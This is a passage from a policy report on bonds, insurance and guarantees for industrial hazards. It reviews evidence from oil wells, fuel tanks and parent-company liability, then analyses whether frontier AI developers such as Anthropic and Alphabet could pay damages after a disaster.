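Most of the remaining cost has fallen on Apache. In June 2026, APA Corporation estimated that the work Apache might still have to do would cost $847m, and expected to recover only $41m of that from the remaining security. Apache had also agreed to lend up to $400m to the company that held the wells. APA earned almost $1.2bn for its shareholders in the first half of 2026, so it can probably afford this. Weil, the law firm that represented Fieldwood, says the plan resolved all the clean-up obligations at no cost to the taxpayer. If so, that was mainly because solvent former owners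 were liable, as the bonds were far too small to cover the work.

Courts have also had to decide whether a surety that pays the government can recover the money from former owners. *Justices Won't Disturb BP, Chevron Win In Well Cleanup Fight* (Goldberg, 2026) reports that courts dismissed one surety's $11m claim against BP and Chevron, and that the Supreme Court declined to intervene in October 2026. Liskow & Lewis, the law firm that represented BP and Chevron, argues that companies selling offshore wells can now rely partly on the bonds that buyers give the government. Sellers can still have to pay costs that the bonds don't cover. *To Determine A Predecessor Lessee's Liability For Decommissioning Costs* (Hainkel, 2026) says that how former owners divide these costs usually depends on contracts they signed many years earlier.

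### Paying injured strangers

People injured in an accident usually have no former owner to pursue, and a bond payable to the regulator may not help them either. Suppose a leak from the abandoned waste site has made 500 neighbours ill. They cannot claim on the $50m bond because it is payable only to the regulator, and the surety guaranteed only that the firm would close the site. If the regulator collects the $50m, it must spend the money on closure. The neighbours have only ordinary claims in the bankruptcy, which in the example above pay 30% of what they are owed.

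Hazardous-waste rules also allow bonds and letters of credit that pay victims. But to collect, a victim needs either the firm's signed agreement that the claim is valid or a final court judgment against the firm. A bankrupt firm may have nobody willing to sign, and the bankruptcy stay blocks the lawsuit needed to get a judgment.

#### Claiming directly from the guarantor

The law can solve this problem by letting victims sue the guarantor directly. US hazardous-waste law allows this when the firm is bankrupt, but the guarantor can still use any defence it would have had against the firm. If the firm lied in its insurance application, for example, the insurer could refuse to pay a neighbour made sick by the waste.

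The law on oil spills from ships protects victims better. They can claim from the guarantor even if the shipowner is solvent. The guarantor can use the owner's defences, but it generally cannot rely on the owner's breach of its contract with the guarantor unless the owner's wilful misconduct caused the spill. This makes the cover more expensive, but the guarantor, unlike the victims, had a chance to investigate the owner.

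#### A claims process

Thousands of separate lawsuits would consume much of the money and take years. After an oil spill, victims generally first send their claims to the company responsible or its guarantor. If they have no settlement after 90 days, they can sue or apply to a public fund, which then tries to recover what it paid. Victims can get paid sooner through the fund, but it may bear most of the cost. One study cited by Boyd found that the fund had recovered only 19% of its spending from the companies responsible.

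After the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010, BP agreed to pay $20bn into a trust. An independent administrator paid more than $6bn to over 220,000 people and businesses in about 18 months. This worked because BP was rich enough to pay and under strong political pressure to do so. In December 2026 BP put $6.1bn into an irrevocable trust to cover what it still owed (Mishra, 2026, *bp establishes $6.1bn trust to cover Deepwater Horizon settlement*). Recipients should now be much safer if BP gets into financial trouble.

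#### Sharing too little money

If a guarantee is too small for all the claims, the first victims to settle may take everything. Bankruptcy can help victims by preventing this. After a bus crash in Texas killed nine people and injured more than 40, the insurer used up a $5m policy by settling with some of the victims. Other victims forced the bus company into bankruptcy, and in 2018 a federal appeals court ruled that the insurance money belonged to the bankruptcy estate, so the bankruptcy court could divide it among all of them.

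Suppose a $100m guarantee has to cover $250m of claims. The result depends heavily on the rule for sharing it.

| Rule | Known injuries ($60m) | Injuries that appear later ($40m) | Property damage ($150m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to settle, if property owners are quickest | $0 | $0 | $100m |
| Same percentage for everyone | $24m | $16m | $60m |
| Injuries before property | $60m | $40m | $0 |

Paying injury claims before property claims is easy to defend if property owners are insured, but it could ruin those who aren't. Whichever claims are paid first, someone has to estimate the injuries that will appear later. The trust that took over the asbestos maker Johns-Manville's liabilities in 1988 paid its first claimants in full and ran short of money within about two years. It later cut payments to 10% of a claim's value, and then to 5%.

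The Price-Anderson Act, which governs nuclear accidents, guards against this. If claims may exceed the liability limit, no more than 15% of the limit (about $2.4bn of the current $16.3bn) can go to victims until a court approves a plan for sharing the money. The plan must set money aside for illnesses that appear later and can rank some kinds of claim above others.

Paying in stages also protects people who fall ill later. In the example, an administrator using the same percentage for everyone could begin by paying 30% of each known claim, which would cost $63m and leave $37m. If the later injuries came to $90m instead of $40m, the money would still cover a third of every victim's losses.

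## Judging whether guarantees reduce harm

A fair payout compensates people after an accident, but a guarantee prevents future accidents only if it changes which firms operate or how carefully they work. Careless firms may leave because no guarantor will accept them, and the firms that stay may take more care because guarantors charge them for risk.

Either change is hard to measure because governments often tighten their rules where accidents are already common. Alberini and Austin (1999), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, compared toxic spills across US states between 1987 and 1995. Some states made polluters strictly liable for cleaning up contaminated sites, while others required proof of negligence. Simple comparisons did not show that strict liability made spills less serious. But states with serious spills were more likely to adopt it, and after accounting for this, Alberini and Austin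 found that strict liability did reduce severity. Their result depends on a model of why states pass laws. A study is more convincing if the timing of the new rule had little to do with the accidents.

### How firms respond to limited liability

In 1973 Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company owned and run by two former Allied employees. Investigators soon found Kepone dust covering the plant's floor and illegal discharges into the James River. The EPA fined Life Sciences $3.8m, but by then the company was worth $32, and it never paid, as Alberini and Austin recount.

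Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for the same behaviour across the US economy. They expected companies to move work with serious long-term risks, such as exposing workers to carcinogens, into small separate firms, so they examined whether more small firms had appeared in riskier industries. The 20% increase mentioned earlier comes from this study. Another version of *Accidents Waiting to Happen* found that small firms may have specialised in riskier production under strict liability, but that their number had not necessarily grown, so dangerous work may move to small firms that already exist.

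A 1998 Supreme Court ruling, *United States v. Bestfoods*, provides stronger evidence. Courts in some regions had made parent companies pay for an insolvent subsidiary's pollution if they controlled the subsidiary or merely had the power to. The Supreme Court limited this liability to parents that had directly operated the polluting site. Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in those regions with plants in regions where parents already had this protection. Their method compares plants with the same parent and plants that use the same chemicals, so a downturn at one company or a change in demand for one chemical should not distort the result.

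Over the next five years, the newly protected parents' plants released 5% to 9% more toxic waste into the ground than the other plants. They also made 15% to 17% fewer changes to their production processes to prevent pollution. Output and employment did not measurably change, so the extra pollution came from less care rather than more production. The effect was concentrated in subsidiaries that were less able to pay, where a parent's liability matters most.

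This is good evidence that parent-company guarantees would affect conduct, but it is indirect, because the ruling removed a backer and a guarantee adds one. The study also measures pounds of chemicals, and a pound in a well-run landfill does much less damage than a pound in a river. A later study reported by the Strategic Management Society, an academic association, found that each extra layer of subsidiaries was associated with 39% more toxic emissions, a much larger figure. But companies may add layers because their business already pollutes heavily, so the layers may explain only a small part of the difference.

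A company can also sell a hazard to a firm with less to lose. In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (2026), Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman followed hundreds of thousands of oil and gas wells in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas from 1992 to 2023. About 8% of wells changed operator in a typical year, and wells with little left to produce tended to go to smaller companies. NBER's summary of the study, *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), reports that five years after a sale, idle wells were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged than idle wells that had not changed hands. For wells that went from a large firm to a small one, the gap was about 9 points compared with wells that stayed with a large firm.

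Small firms may be buying these wells because they can run them more cheaply, and a well that is still useful is not ready to be plugged. The researchers allowed for this by comparing idle wells of similar age, depth and past output, but buyers may know things about a well that aren't in the data. Producing states generally require bonds, so the study also shows what can happen when bonds are too small. Armitage told a podcast by the research institute Resources for the Future that a company might have posted $5,000 to $10,000 for a well that costs $50,000 to plug.

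### The Texas bond requirement

Texas had required bonds from only some oil and gas producers, but in June 2001 it decided to require them from all. The rule took effect in March 2002, and each firm had to comply when it next renewed its yearly licence. The state assigns the renewal months and firms cannot change them, so Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, could compare the output of firms already subject to the new rule with that of similar firms not yet due for renewal.

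The table shows the percentage of firms that left the industry each year, according to Boomhower's online appendix. Each year runs from March to February, and the figures cover firms that were producing before 1997.

| Firms, ranked by output | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 (rule takes effect) | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 10.0% | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Middle fifth | 6.0% | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
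| Largest fifth | 5.3% | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |
| All firms | 6.7% | 9.2% | 14.9% | 5.5% |

Boomhower estimates that the rule raised the overall exit rate by 5 to 7 percentage points. The estimate is 7.5 points when Louisiana is used as a comparison, so a national slump does not explain the increase. The firms that left were mostly tiny. The smallest fifth earned less than about $27,000 a year each. The exit rate then fell below its earlier level, which suggests that some of these firms would have closed within a few years anyway.

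The number of wells that firms leaving the industry abandoned with nobody to plug them fell from about 16 a month to about three. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 23%, and blowouts (uncontrolled releases from a well) by about 69%. Violations fell among small drillers but hardly changed among large ones, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). This fits the theory, since large firms already had enough to lose. The drop came partly from better practice and partly from the drillers with the worst records leaving, but the published figures don't show how much each contributed.

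The bond rule probably caused a burst of well abandonment before the improvement began. The figures on abandoned wells leave this out. They compare firms that left before March 2003 with firms that left later, because no firm with one of the new bonds could have let its licence lapse before then. Small firms that quit in the year before March 2003 instead of buying a bond abandoned about 0.09 wells per lease, about the same as firms that had quit earlier, but more firms than usual were quitting.

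The blowout figure is the least reliable. Boomhower could not match blowouts to particular companies, so he used monthly statewide totals. Blowouts also began falling in June 2001, when the law passed, nine months before any firm needed a bond. Firms may have prepared early, or something else may have caused the fall. Blowouts fell 51% compared with Louisiana, but the margin of error runs from about 5% to 97%.

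### Fuel tanks in Michigan

*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compares two ways of meeting the federal requirement that petrol stations and other owners of underground fuel tanks have $1m of cover per leak, which dates from the late 1980s. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana each set up a state fund to provide this cover. Such funds typically charged $100 a year per tank, whatever its condition, and got most of their money from a fuel tax.

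By the mid-1990s the Michigan and Illinois funds were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax, but Michigan closed its fund to new claims and required tank owners to buy private insurance from July 1995. One large insurer's 2004 prices ranged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. The owner of three 25-year-old tanks could save about $3,300 in premiums by replacing them a year early. Yin and colleagues estimated that replacing them early would add about $2,700 to the cost, so the insurance made early replacement worthwhile.

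| State | Cover from mid-1995 | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1990–94 | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Private insurance | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | State fund | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | State fund | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere because federal rules were phasing out tanks that corrode. But Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 leaks per 100 sites more than Illinois's, a difference equal to 23% of Michigan's initial rate. Yin and colleagues calculate that this extra drop prevented more than 3,000 leaks over eight years and saved about $400m in clean-up costs.

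That estimate may be too high, because Michigan started with older tanks and more leaks, so it had more room to improve. If Michigan's rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached 3.50. The actual rate was 2.56, which is 0.94 lower. That difference is 14% of the starting rate and would mean about 2,000 leaks prevented. Only one state changed its system, so other events in Michigan around 1995 could also have affected the result. Yin and colleagues asked others to repeat the study in the nine states that later closed their funds.

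Owners with private insurance might also have hidden leaks, since reporting one raised the premium by 10% to 20%. Yin and colleagues doubt this because inspectors visited 30% to 40% of Michigan's tanks each year, the fine for not reporting a leak was $11,000 a day, and buyers of petrol stations normally test the soil first.

The study's greatest strength is that it separates the effect of sites closing from the effect of open sites taking more care. Sites closed at almost the same rate in Michigan and Illinois, but those that closed in Michigan had been much more prone to leaks. This accounts for about half of Michigan's advantage over Illinois. The other half came from sites that stayed open throughout. At these sites, the number of tanks over 20 years old stayed the same in Michigan but rose by 31% in Illinois.

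### Whether anyone gets paid

These studies measure pollution, leaks and abandoned wells, not payments to injured people. The closest evidence on payment is about public clean-up costs, and it is discouraging. Texas requires a $250,000 bond from a company with 100 or more wells, while plugging a single well costs $20,000 to $40,000, according to the Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift*. If a company abandoned 100 wells, its bond would cover plugging 6 to 12 of them. In 2015, bonds covered a sixth of the state's clean-up costs, according to the Pulitzer Center (2021).

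The Texas rule reduced abandonment more than one would expect, since a company that can escape a $3m bill by losing $250,000 still has a strong reason to leave. The rule probably worked mainly by screening, because firms that no surety would accept could not stay in business.

A company can pass screening and later decline, so screening cannot protect the public indefinitely. Texas had about 6,000 abandoned wells on its list when the Pulitzer Center reported, and more than 10,000 by late 2025 (Mother Jones, 2025). Boomhower's main comparisons of abandoned wells end in 2008, so they don't show how the rule performed in later oil slumps. Texas has since passed a law on plugging wells that are no longer useful, which regulators must start enforcing in September 2027 (The Texas Tribune, 2025).

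The state funds for fuel tanks had the opposite problem. They paid readily, even for owners who had broken the technical rules, because refusing would have delayed the clean-up. An EPA official told Yin and colleagues that both owners and state legislators tended to see payment as an entitlement. By 2007, eight states' funds were insolvent, with $2bn of unpaid liabilities.

The table sets out which effects each study supports.

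| Study | Careless firms leave | Remaining firms take more care | Victims or the public get paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boomhower, Texas bonds | Yes, mostly very small firms | Probably, but mixed with departures | Fewer abandoned wells to pay for; payments not measured |
| Yin and colleagues, fuel tanks | Yes, about half of the gain over Illinois | Yes, about half of the gain over Illinois | Not measured |
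| Akey and Appel, parent liability | No clear effect on closures | Yes: care fell when liability did | Not measured |
| Armitage and colleagues, well sales | No: risky wells moved to weaker firms | Not tested | Fewer idle wells plugged after a sale |

### The case against compulsory cover

Economists have long warned that insured firms take less care. The Michigan study supports this for flat-price cover, since leaks fell faster once careless owners had to pay more. But every owner in all three states had cover throughout, so the study can't show whether privately insured sites leak less than sites with no cover. The Texas study comes closer to that comparison, because many drillers went from no bond to having one. However, a surety can recover what it pays from the driller, so a bond weakens the driller's reason to be careful much less than insurance does.

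Compulsory cover with a flat price gives firms no reward for safety. In 1997 three private insurers charged between $825 and $1,350 a year for a new three-tank system. For a bare-steel system from 1975, two of them charged $3,800 and $5,610, and the third refused cover. These insurers could easily check a tank's age and material, but they would have found day-to-day maintenance harder to observe, so their prices might have done less to improve it.

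A legislature can also vary the size of the guarantee. Utah now requires larger bonds from companies with more wells at risk of abandonment and lets safer operators pay less, according to *States are taking action to stop future orphaned wells* (2026), a review by the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group. This helps even if sureties consider only solvency, because a company that plugs an idle well will need a smaller bond.

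The objection that cover shuts out small, competent firms is harder to answer. More than a quarter of the smallest Texas producers left in a single year, and some of them must have been careful operators who could not persuade a surety to cover them. Some of their wells stayed open, however. In the year the rule took effect, the smaller 60% of firms transferred 12.8% of their best leases to other operators, compared with 3.9% in the surrounding years. Most of the production that small firms lost moved to larger firms with better records, whereas ageing wells usually pass to small buyers. Small firms' output fell by about 5% when they became subject to the rule. Boomhower suggests that the production Texas lost altogether was expensive, and may have been worth less than the harm it caused.

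In Michigan, private insurance did not drive out noticeably more owners than the state funds did in Illinois and Indiana. Yin and colleagues explain that premiums of $1,000 to $3,000 a year are small compared with the cost of developing a petrol station. The damage to competent small firms therefore depends heavily on the price of insurance relative to their income. A regulator could reduce this damage by giving small firms longer to comply, but exempting them would exempt the firms that changed most in Texas.

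### From fuel leaks to rare disasters

Fuel tanks are unusually well suited to insurance. Michigan had roughly 1,600 leaks a year before 1995, more than enough for insurers to learn which tanks were dangerous. The average clean-up cost $125,000, well within the $1m of required cover, so insurers paid for most of the damage and had good reason to price the risk correctly. When a disaster costs far more than the policy limit, the insurer has no financial reason to care about the excess.

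Suppose instead that an industry has ten firms, each with a 1% chance a year of causing a disaster, and that compulsory insurance halves this risk. The chance of a disaster-free decade would be 37% without the insurance and 61% with it. Such a decade would therefore be very weak evidence that the policy worked, and insurers would have few past claims on which to base their prices. Frontier AI, with only a handful of large firms, is much closer to this example than to Michigan's petrol stations.

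The Michigan improvement does not show how large the effect would be in such an industry, but the finding that firms respond to who will pay is more general. The *Bestfoods* ruling concerned Superfund clean-ups, which cost an average of $43m each, can exceed $1bn, and may come decades after the pollution. Subsidiaries still took less care once their parent companies no longer had to pay. This suggests that large and distant liabilities can influence conduct, although the change was a modest 5% to 9%, and even these clean-ups are far more common than a true catastrophe.

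Regulators who cannot wait for disasters could track lesser failures instead, but these may be a very poor measure of the danger of disaster. In Texas, rule violations fell by about 23% while blowouts fell by about 69%, although the blowout figure is uncertain.

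## What frontier AI developers could pay today

Anthropic, the frontier developer that makes the Claude models, published its accounts in October 2026, shortly before selling shares to the public. Outsiders can now use those accounts to check how much it could pay after a disaster.

### What developers might owe

Developers can owe very large sums without causing a disaster. Anthropic's costs for 2025 included $1.5bn to settle *Bartz*, a class action by authors, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. The case covered about 500,000 books that the company had downloaded from pirate websites, so the settlement came to about $3,000 a book. US copyright law allows up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, or a maximum of about $75bn in this case. Anthropic ended 2025 with $20.3bn in cash and investments, according to *Anthropic, PBC (ANT)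 Financials Overview* by the data service StockAnalysis.

Courts have much less experience with claims that AI injured people. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide. Earlier that year, a federal judge in Florida let a similar case against the chatbot company Character.AI go ahead under product-liability law. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court never made a final ruling on whether a chatbot is a product. Damages for a single death rarely exceed tens of millions of dollars, which a leading developer could easily pay.

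After a large cyberattack, the damages a developer owes might be much smaller than the harm. Suppose criminals use a model to shut down thousands of companies' computers, at a total cost of $20bn. Under US negligence law, companies that have no contract with the developer generally cannot recover purely financial losses, and software contracts usually limit what customers can claim. Victims would also have to show that the developer, and not only the criminals, was responsible.

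Anthropic says in its filing that its models could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that it might face product-liability claims as a result, according to *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026). Nobody knows how large such claims could be. Comparing what a developer could pay with losses of $1bn, $20bn and $1tn requires assuming that courts would award damages for the whole loss.

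### Anthropic's cash and commitments

On June 30, 2026, Anthropic had $131.7bn in cash and short-term investments, out of total assets of $147.4bn. By November it had about $96bn in cash, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Potential Bond Issues May Be Rated Junk Despite $1.1 Trillion Valuation*. It then raised $91.6bn from the public and $26.0bn from seven technology companies, before fees (Anthropic, 2026). That suggests it now has roughly $214bn, or somewhat more if the $96bn excludes short-term investments.

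Damages of $1bn would take about 0.5% of this money, and damages of $20bn about 9%. Anthropic could pay either sum today and stay in business. If it owed $1tn, victims would get at most 21% of their losses.

But Anthropic has promised to spend far more than it has. Its long-term purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, total $900.9bn (Mint, *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*). That total excludes another $150bn to $175bn of possible payments because the contracts do not fix the amounts (National Law Review, *Anthropic’s S-1*). The commitments run until 2045. Only $70.7bn is due in the year after September 2026 (Radar Digital, *Anthropic debt could receive junk rating, Wall Street predicts*, 2026), but about $447.5bn is due by the end of 2030 (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s $900 billion AI spending plan raises junk bond fears*).

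Anthropic can cancel some of these contracts. Muppidi and Hirsch note that it can cancel one with SpaceX from 2027 at 90 days' notice. However, in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, Tully (2026) found that Anthropic could not cancel about 70%, by value, of seven large contracts worth $630bn in total. It must pay for that computing power whether or not it has customers for it.

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96bn, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. If revenue stayed at that level, the company would take in about $288bn by the end of 2030, $159bn less than its commitments. Covering that shortfall would reduce its $214bn to about $55bn. Its other costs, about $7.7bn in the third quarter, would exceed the remainder if they continued at that rate, although some of them are staff pay in shares rather than cash.

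This projection is deliberately pessimistic, since revenue had just grown by 47% in three months. But a lawsuit over a major accident could easily last until 2030, and a company that could have paid $20bn when the accident happened may no longer be able to when the court rules.

#### Who gets paid before victims

Suppose Anthropic fails for commercial reasons with $100bn left, after a court has ordered it to pay victims $20bn. It has borrowed $15bn from banks against its assets, and its suppliers claim $200bn for the rest of their contracts. This is less than the unpaid contract prices because the suppliers can rent the computing power to someone else. The banks take their $15bn first. The victims and suppliers, who are owed $220bn in total, share the remaining $85bn in proportion to their claims. Victims therefore receive 39% of what they are owed, or $7.7bn.

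The $15bn is the size of a real credit facility that banks agreed to provide to Anthropic in September 2026. The banks get security interests that end if at least two of the three main rating agencies rate Anthropic investment grade, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026). Until then, the banks' claims to any money Anthropic borrows under the facility rank ahead of victims' claims.

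Victims may also be unable to claim the chips that run Anthropic's models. In some deals, a separate company borrows money to buy chips and rents them to Anthropic, and the chipmaker Broadcom guarantees most of the debt. The guarantee protects the lenders, not anyone harmed by a model.

### Anthropic under the waste and coal tests

The federal tests for hazardous-waste sites and coal mines use a firm's yearly accounts. The table applies these tests to Anthropic's June accounts as if its financial year had ended then. A waste firm must meet two of the three ratios or have an adequate bond rating. A coal company needs five years in business, and either an adequate rating or both ratios.

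| Requirement | Anthropic on June 30, 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Waste: liabilities below 2 times net worth | Liabilities had to be below $98.2bn; reported debt alone was $109.6bn | Fail |
| Waste: net income plus depreciation above 10% of liabilities | Net loss of $80.7bn in six months | Fail |
| Waste: current assets above 1.5 times current liabilities | $131.7bn of cash and short-term investments is enough if current liabilities were below $87.8bn | Makes no difference after two failures |
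| Waste: latest bond rated at least BBB by Standard and Poor's or Baa by Moody's | No published rating from either | Fail |
| Coal: five years in business | Founded in 2021 | Pass |
| Coal: latest bond rated A or better | BB+ from a smaller agency | Fail |
| Coal: liabilities at most 2.5 times net worth | Liabilities had to be at most $105.3bn; reported debt alone was $109.6bn | Fail |
| Coal: current assets at least 1.2 times current liabilities | The same $131.7bn is enough if current liabilities were at most $109.7bn | Makes no difference, because a coal company needs both ratios |

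Anthropic fails both tests, though some of these results are more certain than others. It certainly fails on earnings, because its assets other than cash and short-term investments totalled only $15.7bn, too little for depreciation to have offset a loss of $80.7bn.

The results for liabilities depend on StockAnalysis's debt figure, which is much higher than those from other sources. The Business Times reports $6.2bn of current debt, in notes that Amazon can convert into shares. According to 许's *Anthropic信用评级曝光*, a Chinese report on Anthropic's credit rating, the company had no debt of its own at the end of June. The most likely explanation is that StockAnalysis includes all of Anthropic's convertible notes at their current value. Without them, the company might meet both limits on liabilities.

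#### Why a rising valuation produces a loss

A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $1bn and can exchange the loan for 10 million shares, worth $100 each. If the share price rises to $300, the note is worth $3bn. If the company accounts for the note at its current value, it records the extra $2bn as an increase in what it owes, and so reports a $2bn loss without paying anyone.

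This happened to Anthropic every year from 2023, with a charge of $1bn that year, $5.4bn in 2024 and $34.3bn in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. In the first half of 2026, notes and similar instruments accounted for $72.4bn of the $80.7bn net loss. The company's operating loss was only $693m, and Tully reports that its operations brought in $3.93bn of cash. It had raised $141.1bn since its founding and still had $131.7bn, according to the newsletter thezvi.

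The earnings ratio could also let a company pass the test because investors had lost confidence in it. If the shares in the example fell from $300 to $150, the company would report a $1.5bn gain on its convertible notes, which might be enough for it to pass. EPA chose its ratios by studying companies whose debts did not change in value with their share prices. An authority could avoid the problem by leaving changes in the value of convertible notes out of the earnings figure.

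When the notes become shares, the liability disappears and net worth rises by the same amount. Anthropic would then probably meet the liabilities ratio, and perhaps the liquidity ratio. It could therefore pass the waste test on its next yearly accounts despite a net loss of about $104bn in the first nine months of 2026. Most of its $900.9bn of commitments would not count as liabilities, because accountants do not normally record a debt for computing power that a supplier has not yet provided.

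Even if Anthropic passed the ratios, the waste test would limit its guarantee to a sixth of its tangible net worth. Adding the November proceeds to the June assets gives $265bn, so even with no liabilities it could guarantee at most $44bn. That limit would rule out a promise to pay $1tn, but a company with $900.9bn of commitments could still qualify to guarantee $20bn without outside backing.

### What a BB+ rating means

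In June 2026 Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA), a smaller competitor of Moody's, Standard and Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, rated Anthropic BB+, one step below investment grade. KBRA had limited information. It received Anthropic's revenue, adjusted operating profit and own forecast for the second quarter, but not its free cash flow. According to 许, the analysts used a "risk score" instead of a full financial model.

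The rating would not help Anthropic under either test in the table, or under BOEM's 2024 rule for offshore wells, which requires investment grade. However, the Department of the Interior's March 2026 proposal would let a former owner back offshore clean-up costs with a rating as low as BB−, two steps below BB+.

The three larger agencies had not published ratings by late October. A month later, bond-fund managers expected them to rate Anthropic one or two steps below investment grade, according to Hindustan Times. Investors had also become more cautious. Junior debt from the company's chip financing first sold at a yield of about 8.5%, but some later traded at yields above 10%. Expectations had been higher earlier in the year, before the company disclosed the full size of its commitments.

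A better rating remains possible. SpaceX quickly obtained investment-grade ratings from all three agencies when it listed in 2026, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the company hopes to do the same. One portfolio manager told The Business Times that Anthropic's current debts would support an investment-grade rating, but that the outcome depends on how the agencies judge the company's commitments, its short history and its dealings with suppliers that also invest in it.

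Even an investment-grade rating would show only that Anthropic was likely to repay its lenders, not that it could pay for a disaster.

At BOEM's 2018 prices for companies rated BB+ to B−, a $20bn surety bond would cost Anthropic $600m a year and require $7bn of collateral. Anthropic could afford that, but sureties might not offer that much cover at any price. For comparison, all surety bonds for US coal mines in 2017 totaled $7.8bn.

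### Why market value is not money for victims

Anthropic's shares were worth about $1.3tn at the end of their first day of trading, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. This value belongs to the shareholders, whom limited liability protects, so it may not be available to pay damages of $1tn even though it appears large enough.

The company itself could try to raise money by selling new shares. But after a court had awarded $1tn in damages, buyers would pay much less because they would know their money was going to victims. A bankruptcy court might instead give victims most of the shares in a reorganised company, as happened with the asbestos maker Johns-Manville. If the business were still worth $1.3tn, the victims could in theory recover the full $1tn.

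That is unlikely after a catastrophe, because share prices depend on future profits. Governments might ban the model that caused the harm, and many of Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. Five of them provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If the business lost 80% of its value, its shares would be worth $260bn, and victims would still be about $740bn short.

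The share price can fall quickly even without a disaster. Anthropic's shares closed at about $97 on November 19 and at $81.90 three trading days later. The fall cut the company's market value by about $200bn, ten times the middle loss in the comparison, but did not change the amount of cash in its bank accounts.

### OpenAI and Alphabet

OpenAI has not yet listed its shares, so outsiders know much less about its ability to pay. In October 2026 it told investors that its annualised revenue was $50bn and would reach $70bn by the end of the year, according to The Paypers. It was reportedly seeking investment at a valuation of $1.25tn. None of the tests uses revenue or valuation, because neither shows what a company has left after paying its debts. Before accepting a promise from OpenAI, an authority would need audited accounts and a list of the company's spending commitments.

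Alphabet, Google's parent, is in a very different position because it earns most of its money from advertising. The table's figures for Alphabet come from its annual report for 2024, which predates the company's heaviest spending on data centres.

| | Anthropic, 2026 | Alphabet, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash and short-term investments | About $214bn after the share sale | $95.7bn |
| Profit or loss | Operating loss of $1.3bn in nine months | Net profit of $100.1bn in the year |
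| Damages of $1bn, as a share of that cash | 0.5% | 1% |
| Damages of $20bn, as a share of that cash | 9% | 21% |
| Damages of $1tn: most that the cash could pay | 21% | 10% |
| Most it could guarantee for itself under the waste test | Nothing, on the June accounts | $49bn |

Anthropic has more cash than Alphabet had, but Alphabet could have replaced $20bn from its profits in less than three months. Alphabet also had $325.1bn of net worth and $125.2bn of liabilities, so it easily met all three ratios in the waste test.

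But Alphabet could not have guaranteed $20bn by that route. A firm's working capital must also be at least six times the sum it guarantees, and Alphabet's $74.6bn would have supported only $12.4bn. The route that uses a credit rating has no such requirement. Alphabet's AA+ rating from S&P and its tangible net worth of $293bn would have let it guarantee up to $49bn.

No sensible version of these tests would let Alphabet rely on its own finances to cover $1tn of damages. But BOEM's offshore rule exempts companies with an investment-grade credit rating from providing additional financial assurance, however large their obligations. If a legislature copied that rule for AI, Alphabet could satisfy it even for a disaster costing several times its net worth.

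### Whether a parent must pay

Alphabet is not automatically liable for harm caused by its subsidiaries. As the *Bestfoods* ruling on polluted sites shows, a US parent company normally has to pay only if it took part in the harmful activity itself or if a court pierces the corporate veil. Alphabet is a holding company, and its subsidiary Google develops and sells the Gemini models. Victims are fairly well protected at present, because Google also runs the advertising business and owns much of the group's wealth.

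If Alphabet moved Gemini into a new company that rented its computers and passed its profits to Alphabet, victims would have less protection, even though the group's accounts would look the same. An authority therefore needs to know which company trains a model, which one sells it and what each owns. It could also require a parent-company guarantee.

Investors in an independent developer have even less reason to expect to pay for harm it causes. Amazon and Google have put billions of dollars into Anthropic, but investors normally risk only what they invested. An investor can, however, face a claim over its own conduct. In the Character.AI case, the Florida judge also let claims against Google proceed, because the family alleged that Google had contributed to the chatbot's technology. Victims would have to prove a similar connection in each case.

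Anthropic also has a subsidiary, which holds 846.8 million of the parent's own shares for charitable purposes. At $81.90 each, the shares would be worth about $69bn, but they would lose value in the same disaster that gave rise to the damages. An authority should therefore not count a company's shares in itself as money available to pay damages.

### The market for AI liability insurance

Outside insurance would be most useful when the developer's own wealth is falling. According to National Law Review, Anthropic says in its filing that a single insurer, and perhaps the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. It also says that it may be unable to buy some AI cover at a reasonable price, or at all, and that its existing insurance may not be enough.

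The warning is plausible for the largest losses, even though a company has good reason to include every possible danger in such a filing, since investors can sue over risks it leaves out. A $1tn claim would use up nearly all the capital of US property and casualty insurers, which together had roughly $1.1tn at the end of 2024 and needed it to back the country's home, car and business policies.

#### Exclusions

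Many older business insurance policies do not mention AI, so they may cover some of the harm it causes. National Law Review compares this with cyberattacks, which insurers at first covered unintentionally under ordinary policies, then excluded and covered through separate cyber insurance.

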